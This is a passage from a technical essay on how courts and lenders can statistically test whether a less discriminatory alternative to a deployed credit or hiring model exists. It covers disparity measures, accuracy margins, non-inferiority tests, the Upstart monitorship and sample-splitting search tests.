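A model's accuracy and disparity depend on the people it scores. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) separates the records a firm has when it builds a model from the applications it decides afterwards. Suppose the invented lender had built two models that looked equally good on its old records and picked one arbitrarily. A year of new applications might show that the other model would have had a smaller gap. A plaintiff could then present that model as an LDA, although the lender could not tell the two apart when it chose.

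Laufer and colleagues would choose the data according to the purpose of the comparison. They consider the earlier records better for judging whether the lender did something wrong and for encouraging lenders to search before they deploy a model. To choose a model for future use, they would use all the data, old and new. One lawsuit may serve both purposes, and they do not say which should prevail. The First Circuit's approach in *Jones* eases the conflict, because an employer could become liable only after it had seen the alternative. A lender that has seen the alternative model and the new figures can no longer claim that it could not have known about them.

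An analyst also has to choose which decisions to pool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that when many employers use one vendor's algorithm, the analyst should examine each position separately. Otherwise, a tool that favours men for one job and women for another could appear to treat the sexes equally.

### Measures of disparity and business need

Most lenders measure disparity by comparing selection rates or average scores, but one participant in the interviews by Black, Bogen and colleagues worked at an institution that compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rate. The institution considered a model low risk if it did not make the historical difference between groups worse. A lender using that measure might never look for an alternative, however large its selection-rate gap.

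A candidate model can also pass on one measure and fail on another. Suppose the invented lender knew whether each of the 4,000 applicants would repay, including those it refused. In group A, 1,500 people would repay, and in group B, 1,200 would. The totals below match the earlier figures for both models.

| | Deployed, group A | Deployed, group B | Candidate, group A | Candidate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
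| Approved | 1,200 | 900 | 1,170 | 930 |
| Approved and would repay | 1,140 | 855 | 1,146 | 845 |
| Approved and would default | 60 | 45 | 24 | 85 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 24.0% | 28.8% | 23.6% | 29.6% |
| Correct decisions | 79.0% | 80.5% | 81.1% | 78.0% |

The candidate narrows the selection-rate gap from 15 points to 12. But in group B it approves 40 more people who would default and 10 fewer who would repay, so the gap in refusal rates among applicants who would repay widens from 4.8 points to 6.0. Whether the candidate is less discriminatory therefore depends on which gap is measured.

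Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, argue that fair-lending practice focuses too narrowly on approval and interest rates and should give more attention to how accurately a model predicts creditworthiness in each group. Courts have mostly compared selection rates, so a plaintiff could still present this candidate as an LDA. It would be a poor one for many people in group B, because a loan they cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal.

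The measure of business need matters just as much. Auerbach and colleagues studied an algorithm that a hospital used to enrol patients in an extra-care programme. They first measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had. By that measure, they could show that another algorithm would be more accurate for both Black and white patients, with a smaller disparity. When they used expected health costs instead, they could no longer show an improvement. A hospital that described its need as finding the sickest patients would therefore have a much weaker defence than one that described it as finding the patients with the highest expected costs.

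Upstart's lending model raised a similar problem. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report of the law firm that led the monitoring, describes an alternative that predicted default about as well as Upstart's own model. But Upstart also wanted to predict early repayment, which affects how much a loan earns, and the alternative did worse on a measure that combined the two. A deployer has to state its business need at step two, so a court could reasonably hold it to the same measure of that need at step three.

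### Which models count

An alternative has to be something the deployer could use. The hospital had room for only 3% of its patients, so Auerbach and colleagues considered only algorithms that would enrol about that share. Without the limit, an algorithm could have removed any gap in enrolment by enrolling everyone. Other restrictions might require that a higher income never lowers a credit score, or exclude group membership as an input.

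Relman Colfax also would not have recommended an alternative that helped one protected group but created a significant new disparity for another, or one that predicted risk meaningfully less accurately for some protected groups. The invented lender's candidate might fail the second condition.

The wider the class of models, the more it favours the plaintiff over the deployer. If the deployer could add restrictions after seeing a candidate model, it could probably find one that excluded that model. The restrictions should therefore come from needs the deployer had before the dispute began.

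### Dominance and the three margins

With the measures chosen, one can define what it means for a candidate to be better. Let *a* and *b* be a model's accuracy for groups A and B, and let *d* be the size of its disparity, whichever group it favours. The subscript 0 marks the deployed model and 1 the candidate. Auerbach and colleagues say that the candidate improves on the deployed model if

a₁ / a₀ > 1 + Δa,

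b₁ / b₀ > 1 + Δb, and

d₁ / d₀ < 1 − Δd.

The three Δs are the margins. The deployed model is "improvable" if at least one admissible model meets all three conditions. A positive Δa or Δb requires a gain in accuracy, and a negative one allows a loss. Setting Δd to 0.1 requires the candidate to remove more than a tenth of the disparity.

If accuracy means the share of correct decisions, the ratios for the invented lender's candidate are 1.027 for group A, 0.969 for group B and 0.80 for the selection-rate gap. The candidate fails if all margins are zero, because it is less accurate for group B. It also fails if the lender tolerates a 3% loss of accuracy in each group, but passes if the lender tolerates 4%.

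The definition can also use a single accuracy figure for all applicants. The candidate makes 3,182 correct decisions and the deployed model makes 3,190, a loss of 0.25%, so the candidate would pass with a tolerance of 1%. This version is closer to the law because a lender's business need is usually the performance of its whole loan book. The group-by-group version protects applicants better, but it lets a deployer reject alternatives that would meet its business needs.

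When all three margins are zero, the candidate must be more accurate for both groups and have a smaller disparity. Auerbach and colleagues call this FA-dominance, for fairness and accuracy. It is even stricter than the "equally effective" standard of *Wards Cove*, because a model with the same accuracy and no disparity would fail.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses a weaker definition of dominance. A model dominates another if it is no worse on any of the three measures and better on at least one. This definition admits the equally accurate model, but it also admits a model that is more accurate with the same disparity, and so is not less discriminatory. The closest match to *Wards Cove* would require accuracy at least as high and a strictly smaller disparity.

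Even that match is hard to use with real data. If the plaintiff must show a strict gain at the 5% significance level, a candidate that is truly just as accurate will pass the accuracy test only about one time in 20. A small negative margin fixes this. With Δa and Δb at −0.01, the plaintiff only has to show that the candidate loses less than 1% of the deployed model's accuracy.

The size of the margin is partly a legal judgment, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that few financial institutions apply rigid rules. Relman Colfax warns that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely, if ever, adopt an alternative. Developers have tuned the deployed model for the chosen measure, so most alternatives will score at least slightly worse on it.

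Upstart and its monitor never agreed on a margin. The monitor used the range of uncertainty around the deployed model's performance, while Upstart estimated the difference in performance between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference. Upstart's comparison is more direct, but it does not establish how large a difference would matter to the business. The monitor wanted to answer that question, but the width of its range depended on the amount of data, not on how large a loss the business could accept. A fixed margin would be better, such as the loss of performance at which the lender would normally rebuild its model.

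Auerbach and colleagues test many sets of margins rather than relying on one. For the hospital, they found that an alternative could cut the disparity by as much as 64% with no loss of accuracy for either group. When results are reported this way, a court can choose the margins and find the corresponding result. But if the parties choose the margins after seeing the results, each will pick the ones that help its case.

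### The burden of proof and the null hypothesis

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, and the evidence needed to reject it to the burden of proof. The plaintiff has the burden of proof at step three of a Title VII case, so the null hypothesis is that no admissible model improves on the deployed one by the required margins. For a particular candidate model, the null hypothesis is that the model fails at least one of the three conditions, so the plaintiff must produce convincing evidence that it meets all three.

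In a civil case, a plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. A 5% significance level limits how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis, which is a different and often more demanding standard. A court that required significance at 5% on every condition could reject an alternative it thought was probably better.

A deployer that wants to certify that no less discriminatory alternative (LDA) exists must reverse the null hypothesis, starting from the claim that one does exist and producing enough evidence to reject it. This matters in practice because New Jersey's rule requires defendants in housing and mortgage cases to show that no LDA exists.

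A nonsignificant result on the plaintiff's test should not count as a pass, because a lender could then improve its chances of passing by collecting less data. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes a procedure for disparities that does count such a result as a pass, issuing "a certificate of fairness" whenever the data do not reject the null hypothesis of zero disparity. Under that rule, the version of the invented lender with only 40 applicants per group would get a certificate despite its 15-point gap, because the gap was not statistically significant.

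Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation. The null hypothesis is that the disparity is at least as large as some tolerance, and the firm has to disprove it. In practice, the analyst calculates a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to a separate 5% test at each end of the tolerated range. There are three possible results, shown here for a tolerance of five percentage points in either direction:

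| Applicants per group | Observed gap | 90% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 points | −3.2 to 33.2 | Insufficient information |
| 2,000 | 15 points | 12.4 to 17.6 | Fail |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 0.2 to 0.4 | Pass |

An ordinary significance test would have cleared the first lender and flagged the third. Huang and Hooker require the analyst to set the tolerance and make every other choice before looking at the data, because choosing afterwards undermines the stated error rates.

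The right test also depends on what will happen to a model that fails. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where the priority is avoiding false accusations, from screening for one, where the priority is catching problems early. A court deciding liability needs a certification test, but a lender checking its own model would usually be better off with a screening test.

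Certifying that no LDA exists is much harder than certifying one model's disparity, because the claim covers every admissible model. Auerbach and colleagues point out that their own test may find no improvement because there is too little data, or because the search method was too weak to find an alternative that exists. A deployer could exploit this by searching badly. The certificate also needs a margin above zero, since no sample can rule out a model whose gap is smaller by a thousandth of a point. Hays and colleagues aim to certify only that further retraining is unlikely to reduce the disparity by much.

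### Alternatives fitted in hindsight

All these comparisons assume that a candidate's results on past applicants reliably indicate how it would treat new ones. Laufer and colleagues show that this assumption can fail badly. Suppose a court measures accuracy on the lender's old records, where repayment is known, and disparity on more recent applications. If no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff can propose a rule that approves everyone in the old records who repaid, refuses everyone who defaulted, and approves every recent applicant. This rule has perfect accuracy on the first dataset and no disparity on the second, but it is useless for deciding any other application.

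A court would reject such an obvious trick, but there is no clear boundary between it and ordinary machine learning. A nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case, also makes no mistakes on the records it learned from. Developers normally guard against this by testing models on data held out from training. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court has no held-out data when it evaluates a plaintiff's model, because the plaintiff could have fitted the model to all the available data. If measured performance were the only requirement, a plaintiff could almost always win.

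They therefore define an LDA by its expected performance on new people. A candidate model qualifies if one can reasonably project that it will be at least as accurate as the deployed model and have a significantly smaller selection-rate disparity. A court would have to judge whether that projection is reasonable. Two models of the same type are fairly easy to compare, since the one that does better on representative data will probably do better in future. The court should be more sceptical if a plaintiff offers a complex neural network to replace a simple formula, because a complex model can more easily memorise past cases.

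This standard is sensible but vague, and Laufer and colleagues do not fully specify how to make the projections. Their claim that courts have no held-out data also seems too strong. A court could withhold some of the lender's records from both sides' experts until each side had committed to a model. It could also wait for data on new applicants, though repayment can take years to observe.

A deployer might object that less discriminatory models are mathematically impossible or too hard to find. Laufer and colleagues find some truth in both objections but call the limits "weak". For the first, they define a model's usefulness as the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of defaulters it approves, where λ sets how much the second kind of error matters. A model with no selection-rate gap can be at least as useful as the deployed one if and only if the deployed model's usefulness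 is no higher than

1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and r₁ and r₂ are the shares of groups 1 and 2 who would repay. Group 1 has the higher share. For the invented lender with λ = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.741 × 0.15 ≈ 0.889.

A perfect model would approve 1,500 people in group A and 1,200 in group B, a gap of 15 points. Closing the gap with the least loss of usefulness means refusing 300 good borrowers in group A. That leaves 2,400 of the 2,700 good borrowers approved, which gives the threshold of 0.889. The deployed model's usefulness is only 0.658, so the lender cannot argue that a gap is unavoidable at that level of accuracy. But the rule behind the threshold requires knowing in advance who will repay, so the theorem does not show that the lender could build such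 a model.

The second objection is about computing time. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any model is at least as useful with a smaller disparity is NP-complete, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. They also prove that an efficient method can get as close as desired to the smallest possible disparity. If an LDA must reduce the disparity by some minimum amount, the difficulty largely disappears, which is another reason to set Δd above zero. Both proofs assume complete information about the population, so a lender working from a sample still faces the statistical problem.

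They also tried a simple search on two public datasets. They retrained models, picked the one out of 100 with the smallest disparity on an evaluation sample, and checked it on a separate test sample. On a dataset about income, the chosen models had disparities 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average of the 100. The chosen random forests, which combine many decision trees, were also slightly more useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the disparity was already tiny, they found no significant reduction.

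The search often missed the model with the smallest disparity in the test sample. On the income data, it found that model between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of model and how the researchers retrained it. On the German data, it did so less than 2% of the time, about as often as expected from picking at random. An honest developer will therefore often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues conclude that it may be unwise to punish firms for considering and rejecting such a model, as the 2019 proposal to base liability on rejected alternatives would do.

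## Comparing the deployed model with one alternative

The comparison is simplest when the plaintiff names one candidate model before anyone looks at the test sample. If the plaintiff tried many models on that sample and put forward the best, that model's results would tend to overstate how well it performs.

Suppose the invented lender's 4,000 applicants are the test sample, and the plaintiff proposes a new candidate model that approves 1,180 people from group A (59%) and 960 from group B (48%). The deployed model approved 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so the selection-rate gap falls from 15 points to 11. The plaintiff has to show that this 4-point reduction is more than sampling error, and that the candidate still predicts repayment well enough.

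### The reduction in the gap

A careless analyst might treat the four selection rates as if they came from four separate sets of people. The variance of a figure is the square of its standard error. For a selection rate *p* measured on *n* people it is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of independent figures add up. The standard error of the reduction would then be

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.59 × 0.41 + 0.48 × 0.52) / 2,000] ≈ 0.0221,

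or 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of 4 ± 4.3 points. Since that includes zero, the lender could argue that the candidate may not reduce the gap at all.

But the rates are not independent, because both models scored the same people. If the sample happens to contain unusually many strong applicants from group A, both models will approve more of them, and most of that accident cancels out when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other. The models differ only on a few people:

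| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both models approve | 57% | 43% |
| Only the deployed model approves | 3% | 2% |
| Only the candidate approves | 2% | 5% |
| Both models refuse | 38% | 50% |

A paired comparison scores each applicant 1 if only the candidate model approves them, −1 if only the deployed model does, and 0 if the models agree. A group's average score is the change in its selection rate, which is −1 point in group A and +3 points in group B. The gap therefore shrinks by 4 points, as before.

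The variance of the numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Every disagreement has a square of 1 and every agreement a square of 0, so the average square is simply the share of people on whom the models disagree. If *b* is the share whom only the deployed model approves and *c* the share whom only the candidate approves, the variance is

b + c − (c − b)².

That gives 0.05 − 0.01² = 0.0499 for group A and 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691 for group B. The standard error of the reduction is

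√(0.0499/2,000 + 0.0691/2,000) ≈ 0.0077,

and the 95% interval becomes 4 ± 1.5 points, or 2.5 to 5.5. The careless method would need more than eight times as many applicants to be this precise.

The interval can also show whether the reduction exceeds a minimum size. If the required reduction were 1.5 points, a tenth of the original gap, the candidate would pass because the whole interval lies above 1.5. If it were 3 points, the data would be inconclusive, even though the estimate is 4. Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, required only that a reduction be statistically significant, and knew of no court or agency that had also required a minimum size.

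Relman Colfax checked significance with the bootstrap, a method that replaces the formula with repeated sampling. For the invented lender, a computer would draw 2,000 applicants at random from each group's 2,000, allowing repeats and keeping each applicant's two decisions together. It would then recalculate the reduction, repeat both steps thousands of times and measure how much the result varied. Auerbach and colleagues also use the bootstrap, because it avoids the need to derive a new standard error for each measure of fairness or accuracy.

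### Testing for an acceptable loss of accuracy

Pairing works for accuracy as well. Whenever the two models disagree about approving someone, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 240 of the 4,000 applicants, and the deployed model is right about 126 of these people and the candidate about 114. (This assumes the lender knows whether all 240 would repay, although the deployed model refused 140 of them.) The other 3,760 applicants make no difference, since the models are both right or both wrong about each of them. The candidate therefore makes 12 fewer correct decisions, a loss of 0.3 percentage points, with a standard error of

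√[(240/4,000 − 0.003²) / 4,000] ≈ 0.0039,

or 0.39 points.

Proving exactly equal accuracy would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* points out. Drug companies have the same difficulty. Giving patients a placebo would be unethical when a serious illness already has an effective treatment, so a company compares its new drug with the existing one. It tries to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a margin set in advance. This is a non-inferiority test, which the US Food and Drug Administration explains in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016).

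Let *L* be the candidate's true loss of accuracy and *M* the margin. The null hypothesis is that L ≥ M, meaning that the candidate is unacceptably worse. The analyst calculates a lower bound for the candidate's accuracy relative to the deployed model's:

−0.3 − 1.645 × 0.387 ≈ −0.94 points.

Only a loss that is too large counts against the candidate, so the test puts the whole 5% risk of error on that side. The multiplier is therefore 1.645 rather than 1.96.

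The candidate passes if this bound is above −M. It passes with a margin of one point and fails with a margin of half a point. It also cannot be shown to be superior, which would require a bound above zero. Failing the half-point test does not mean that the loss exceeds half a point. The best estimate of the loss is still 0.3 points, and a judge who asked only what was more likely than not could reasonably conclude that the loss is smaller than half a point.

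Whether the candidate passes at a margin of one point also depends on how the test is set up. Drug regulators usually allow a 2.5% risk of error on one side, which restores the multiplier of 1.96 and moves the bound to −1.06, so the candidate would fail. It would also fail if the tolerance were 1% of the deployed model's accuracy, because that model classifies 79.75% of applicants correctly and 1% of that is only 0.80 percentage points. Passing in each group separately is harder still. If the loss were 0.3 points in both groups, the bounds would be about −1.1 for group A and −1.3 for group B. The parties therefore need to agree on the error rate, the unit and the groups, as well as the margin, before they see any results.

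### What the margin should depend on

Drug regulators often start from the benefit of the existing treatment. In the FDA's example of reteplase, a drug for heart attacks, earlier trials showed that the existing drug reduced the death rate by at least 2.1 percentage points. The agency wanted any new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so the company had to rule out an increase in the death rate of more than 1.05 points. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

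One can do the same calculation for the lender. Approving everyone would be the right decision for the 2,700 applicants who would repay, or 67.5%, so the deployed model adds 12.25 points. Requiring an alternative to keep half of that gain would allow a loss of about six points, which no lender would accept. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a treatment's large benefit does not make a large loss acceptable. The acceptable loss has to be based on its practical consequences, which for a lender are probably financial.

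The two agencies seem to differ on whether a drug's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA says they may, for example if the new drug is safer. The European draft would not let a company widen the margin for an advantage it merely expects. The company should demonstrate the advantage, and regulators can then weigh it against the loss of efficacy. By analogy, a plaintiff might argue for a wider margin because the candidate model reduces the disparity. A court that insists on equal effectiveness would probably refuse, since reducing the disparity doesn't change the lender's need. The argument is more plausible under the *Albemarle* wording, which requires only that the alternative "also serve" that need.

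A candidate can pass a non-inferiority test and still be worse than the deployed model. With 40,000 applicants and the same proportions, the 95% interval for the loss would run from 0.06 to 0.54 points. The candidate would pass with a one-point margin even though the data showed it to be slightly worse. The FDA describes the same possibility for drugs.

It also warns that careless trials make two treatments look more alike than they are. Wrongly recorded outcomes have the same effect when two models are compared. If a lender recorded a random 10% of outcomes wrongly, a true loss of 1.5 points would show up as about 1.2. Such errors usually make a difference harder to prove, but here they help the plaintiff by making the loss look smaller, so a court should check the data's quality before accepting a pass.

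### Why "no significant difference" is a bad rule

The lack of a significant difference in accuracy between a candidate and the deployed model is not enough to justify accepting the candidate, because almost any candidate would meet that standard on a small enough sample. The lender's candidate would meet it, with a p-value of about 44%.

Take a much worse candidate that disagrees with the deployed model about 15% of applicants. The deployed model is right about two-thirds of these people, so the candidate loses five points of accuracy. Here is how the two candidates fare, assuming that each sample shows exactly the true loss:

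| True loss | Applicants | p-value for a difference | "No significant difference" | Non-inferiority, one-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100 | 19% | Pass | Fail (bound −11.3) |
| 5 points | 4,000 | Below 0.1% | Fail | Fail (bound −6.0) |
| 0.3 points | 4,000 | 44% | Pass | Pass (bound −0.94) |
| 0.3 points | 40,000 | 1.4% | Fail | Pass (bound −0.50) |

The shortcut accepts the bad candidate when there is little data. On samples of 100, it would do so about three times in four. When there is plenty of data, it rejects the good candidate.

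Researchers have made this error for decades. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had failed to find a difference, and only 23% used a proper test with a margin set in advance. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, still reminds biologists that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the null hypothesis but never for it.

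### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's dispute with Relman Colfax was partly about pairing. The company judged its models by a combined error score for default and early repayment, where lower is better. To estimate the score, it divided its past borrowers into parts, trained the model on all but one part, and tested it on the part left out. It repeated this until each part had been left out once, then averaged the scores.

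Relman Colfax calculated from five such tests that the average had a standard error of 10 points. Upstart must have known that its model's performance could vary by that much, the firm reasoned, and had decided to use the model anyway. An alternative that scored no more than 10 points worse should therefore meet the same business need. The firm concentrated on two alternatives:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
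|---|---|---|
| Error score compared with Upstart's model | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Within one standard error (10 points) | Yes | No |
| Within two standard errors (20 points) | Yes | Yes |
| Change in applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not already changed its model. Model 4 would have brought every group's approval rate to at least 90% of its comparison group's, but the firm considered the loss of performance too large. The profit figures are less reliable than they look because they are calculated as if the predictions of Upstart's own model were correct. An alternative can therefore appear less profitable merely because its predictions differ from that model's.

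Upstart instead tested both models on identical parts of the data and looked at at least 15 paired differences. This was the right way to measure which model is more accurate, because a batch of borrowers whose outcomes are hard to predict raises both models' errors. Much of the 10-point uncertainty is therefore shared and has little bearing on the difference between them.

The monitor's range narrows as the amount of data grows. For the invented lender, the deployed model's accuracy has a standard error of 0.64 points on 4,000 applicants, so the candidate's loss of 0.3 points would be acceptable. On 40,000 applicants, the standard error falls to 0.20 points, and the same loss would be unacceptable. The European Medicines Agency objects to a similar practice in drug trials, where a company that cannot run a large enough trial picks an "arbitrary achievable margin" instead. Relman Colfax itself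 noted that using 15 tests rather than five would cut its range to about 5 points, which Model 2 would only just have met. The firm thought 5 points was probably too narrow, because repeated tests on the same borrowers are not independent.

Relman Colfax tested whether a loss of this size would matter in practice. It trained a baseline model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and when the firm divided those loans into five parts, the alternative did better on two of them. Borrowers' circumstances change, so a small advantage on past data may not last. But the test covered only one quarter and used a simplified version of Upstart's model. The firm had also used data that included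 the 2019 loans to decide which inputs the alternative should drop, which may have helped the alternative.

Upstart had some business reason to be strict about accuracy. According to Relman Colfax's final report in 2024, the company argued that it depends on money from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy. Upstart would typically update its model for an improvement of a single point, which supports its argument and makes a loss of 4.8 points hard to call trivial.

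Upstart rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy but adopted nearly all the other recommendations. One was to search for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate is significantly lower than its comparison group's and below 90% of it. But Upstart planned to use its newer search method, adversarial debiasing, mainly when that ratio fell below 80%, citing the cost. It also offered its own less discriminatory alternative and said its approach could substantially reduce approval disparities, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). The monitor did not validate that claim.

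A non-inferiority test could have compared Upstart's paired differences with a fixed margin. Model 2 might still have failed, but the dispute would then have been about the margin.

### How many applicants a test needs

The power of a test is its probability of detecting an effect that exists, and researchers often aim for 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, the measured reduction in the gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. Measured reductions vary around the true one, and 80% of them fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% power, the true reduction must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

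To detect a 4-point reduction, the lender needs a standard error of at most 4/2.80 ≈ 1.43 points. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, this means

√(0.0499/n_A + 0.0691/n_B) ≤ 0.0143.

With groups of equal size, about 585 people in each would be enough. If group A were enormous, the first term would almost vanish, but the lender would still need about 340 people from group B. No amount of data on group A can make up for having fewer. This is what happens to the test when the total stays at 4,000 and group B shrinks:

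| Group A | Group B | 95% interval for a 4-point reduction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2,000 | ± 1.5 points | Over 99% |
| 3,600 | 400 | ± 2.7 points | 83% |
| 3,900 | 100 | ± 5.2 points | 33% |

In the last row, the two models would produce different decisions for only seven people in group B. The formula is unreliable with numbers this small, so an analyst should use a method designed for small numbers.

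Accuracy usually needs a larger sample than the gap does. For a non-inferiority test, what counts is the distance between the true loss and the margin. The multipliers are now 1.645 and 0.84, so the number of applicants needed is roughly

n = (share of disagreements) × [(1.645 + 0.84) / (M − L)]².

With the models disagreeing about 6% of applicants, the totals for 80% power are:

| True loss | One-point margin | Half-point margin |
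|---|---|---|
| None | 3,700 | 14,800 |
| 0.3 points | 7,600 | 93,000 |

The lender's sample was therefore too small for this candidate. If the true loss is 0.3 points, a sample of 4,000 gives the candidate only a 56% chance of passing a test with a one-point margin. The candidate must also pass the test on the gap. Because it must pass both tests, neither needs a stricter threshold, but its chance of passing both is at most its chance of passing the harder one.

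If a court wanted the same assurance about accuracy for group B alone, where the models disagree more often, the lender would need about 8,800 applicants from that group. Few lenders could supply that many from a small minority. Under Title VII, the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so if the same standard applied to hiring, plaintiffs from the smallest groups would have the least chance of proving that an alternative exists.

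The lender can measure the gap without knowing who repaid, so it can run both models on every old application from group B that it has kept, as long as its applicants have not changed much. To compare accuracy, it needs outcomes only for the people the models disagree about, which would be roughly 460 of the 7,600.

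## Testing an alternative that was found by searching

A plaintiff who tries 100 models on that sample and presents the best has chosen it partly for its luck.

Suppose 100 candidate models all have exactly the same selection-rate gap in the population as the invented lender's deployed model, so none is an LDA. On the lender's 4,000 applicants, some will appear to have a smaller gap than the deployed model and some a larger one. In a paired comparison, each measured difference has a standard error of 0.77 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 100 candidates will appear to narrow the gap by 2.5 standard errors on average, or 2.5 × 0.77 ≈ 1.9 points. An analyst who didn't know about the other 99 would calculate a p-value of about 1% and call the reduction significant.

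| Models tried | Average apparent reduction for the best one | Chance that at least one looks significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 points | 22% |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 92% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | Nearly 100% |

Real candidates are rarely independent. Models trained on the same records make many of the same decisions, so their chance errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two candidates' errors were 0.5, the best of 100 would look about 1.4 points better rather than 1.9.

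Real candidates also differ in their true gaps, which is why searching is worthwhile. Suppose the true reductions vary around zero with a standard deviation of one point. The candidate that looks best out of 100 will then appear to narrow the gap by about 3.2 points but will really narrow it by about 2.0 on average, so the sample overstates the improvement by more than half. Accuracy will also be overstated if the searcher discards candidates that look too inaccurate, because some of those kept will have looked accurate enough only by chance.

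### Three remedies

The cleanest remedy is to test the chosen candidate on new applicants. The lender can measure the gap as soon as they apply, but it may have to wait years to learn who repays. Each sample can also provide an independent test only once, because if the candidate fails and the plaintiff adjusts it and tries again on the same people, those people have become part of the search.

Another remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of candidates grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so with 100 candidates a 5% level becomes 0.05%. The best candidate must then reduce the measured gap by at least 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96. The count must include the models the searcher threw away. The correction is also stricter than necessary when candidates resemble one another. Some methods have no separate candidates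 to count. Training with a fairness penalty, for example, searches a continuous range of possible models.

Sample splitting removes the need for the count. The analyst randomly sets aside half the applicants, searches on the other half for as long as they like, and tests only the final choice on the half set aside. This leaves less data for both the search and the test. With 2,000 test applicants instead of 4,000, the standard error of the reduction rises from 0.77 to 1.09 points, and the search is less likely to find a good model.

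For a candidate that truly narrows the gap by three points, the remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | Reduction the sample must show | Chance that the candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 new applicants | 1.5 points | 97% |
| The same 4,000, corrected for 100 candidates | 2.7 points | 66% |
| Half of the 4,000 set aside | 2.1 points | 79% |

With only ten candidates, the correction would do better than splitting, at 86%. Splitting is most useful when the number of candidates searched is large or unknown.

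### A test that allows any search

Auerbach and colleagues built their test on sample splitting. Its null hypothesis is that the deployed model is not improvable, meaning that no admissible model beats it by the chosen margins. The test has six steps:

1. Split the data at random into two halves.
2. Use any search method to choose one candidate from the first half.
3. On the second half, calculate a p-value for each of the three claims: that the candidate is sufficiently accurate for group A, that it is sufficiently accurate for group B, and that it reduces the disparity sufficiently.
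4. Keep the largest of the three p-values.
5. Repeat the whole process, including the search, on many new random splits.
6. Reject the null hypothesis if the median of the p-values kept is below half the chosen significance level. For a test at 5%, the median must be below 2.5%.

Suppose the lender's analyst uses seven splits and keeps p-values of 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.5%, 2.1%, 3.8%, 7% and 22%. The median, 2.1%, is below the threshold, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that a better model exists, even though three of the seven p-values are above the threshold.

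The search in step 2 can use any method because the null hypothesis covers every admissible model. If the null hypothesis is true, any model the search picks fails at least one of the three conditions. The second half of the data played no part in the choice, so the candidate can be tested on it as if it had been named in advance. A bad search method can miss a real improvement, but it can't make false positives more common.

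Keeping the largest p-value guards against accepting a candidate that meets only two of the three conditions. Suppose a candidate is more accurate for group A and has a smaller disparity, but is less accurate for group B. The p-value for group B will fall below 5% no more than 5% of the time, and neither will the largest of the three p-values, since it is at least as high. The analyst therefore doesn't need to correct for running three tests.

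The p-values in step 3 come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the second half of the data. If the candidate reduced the gap by four points and the margin is zero, the p-value is the share of resamples in which the estimated reduction is at least four points larger than the original estimate.

The bootstrap is reliable only under certain conditions:

- **Independent applicants.** If some people applied several times, the sample contains less information than its size suggests.
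- **Enough people in each group.** Auerbach and colleagues prove that their test is valid in large samples. That is little comfort when the second half contains only 40 people from group B.
- **Some disagreement between the models.** If both models make the same decisions, every draw shows a difference of zero and the p-value means nothing.
- **A gap that is not too close to zero.** The size of a gap ignores its direction, so it stops falling and starts rising as the gap passes through zero. Near that point the bootstrap can misjudge the sampling error, which is awkward because a candidate with almost no gap is what the search is looking for.

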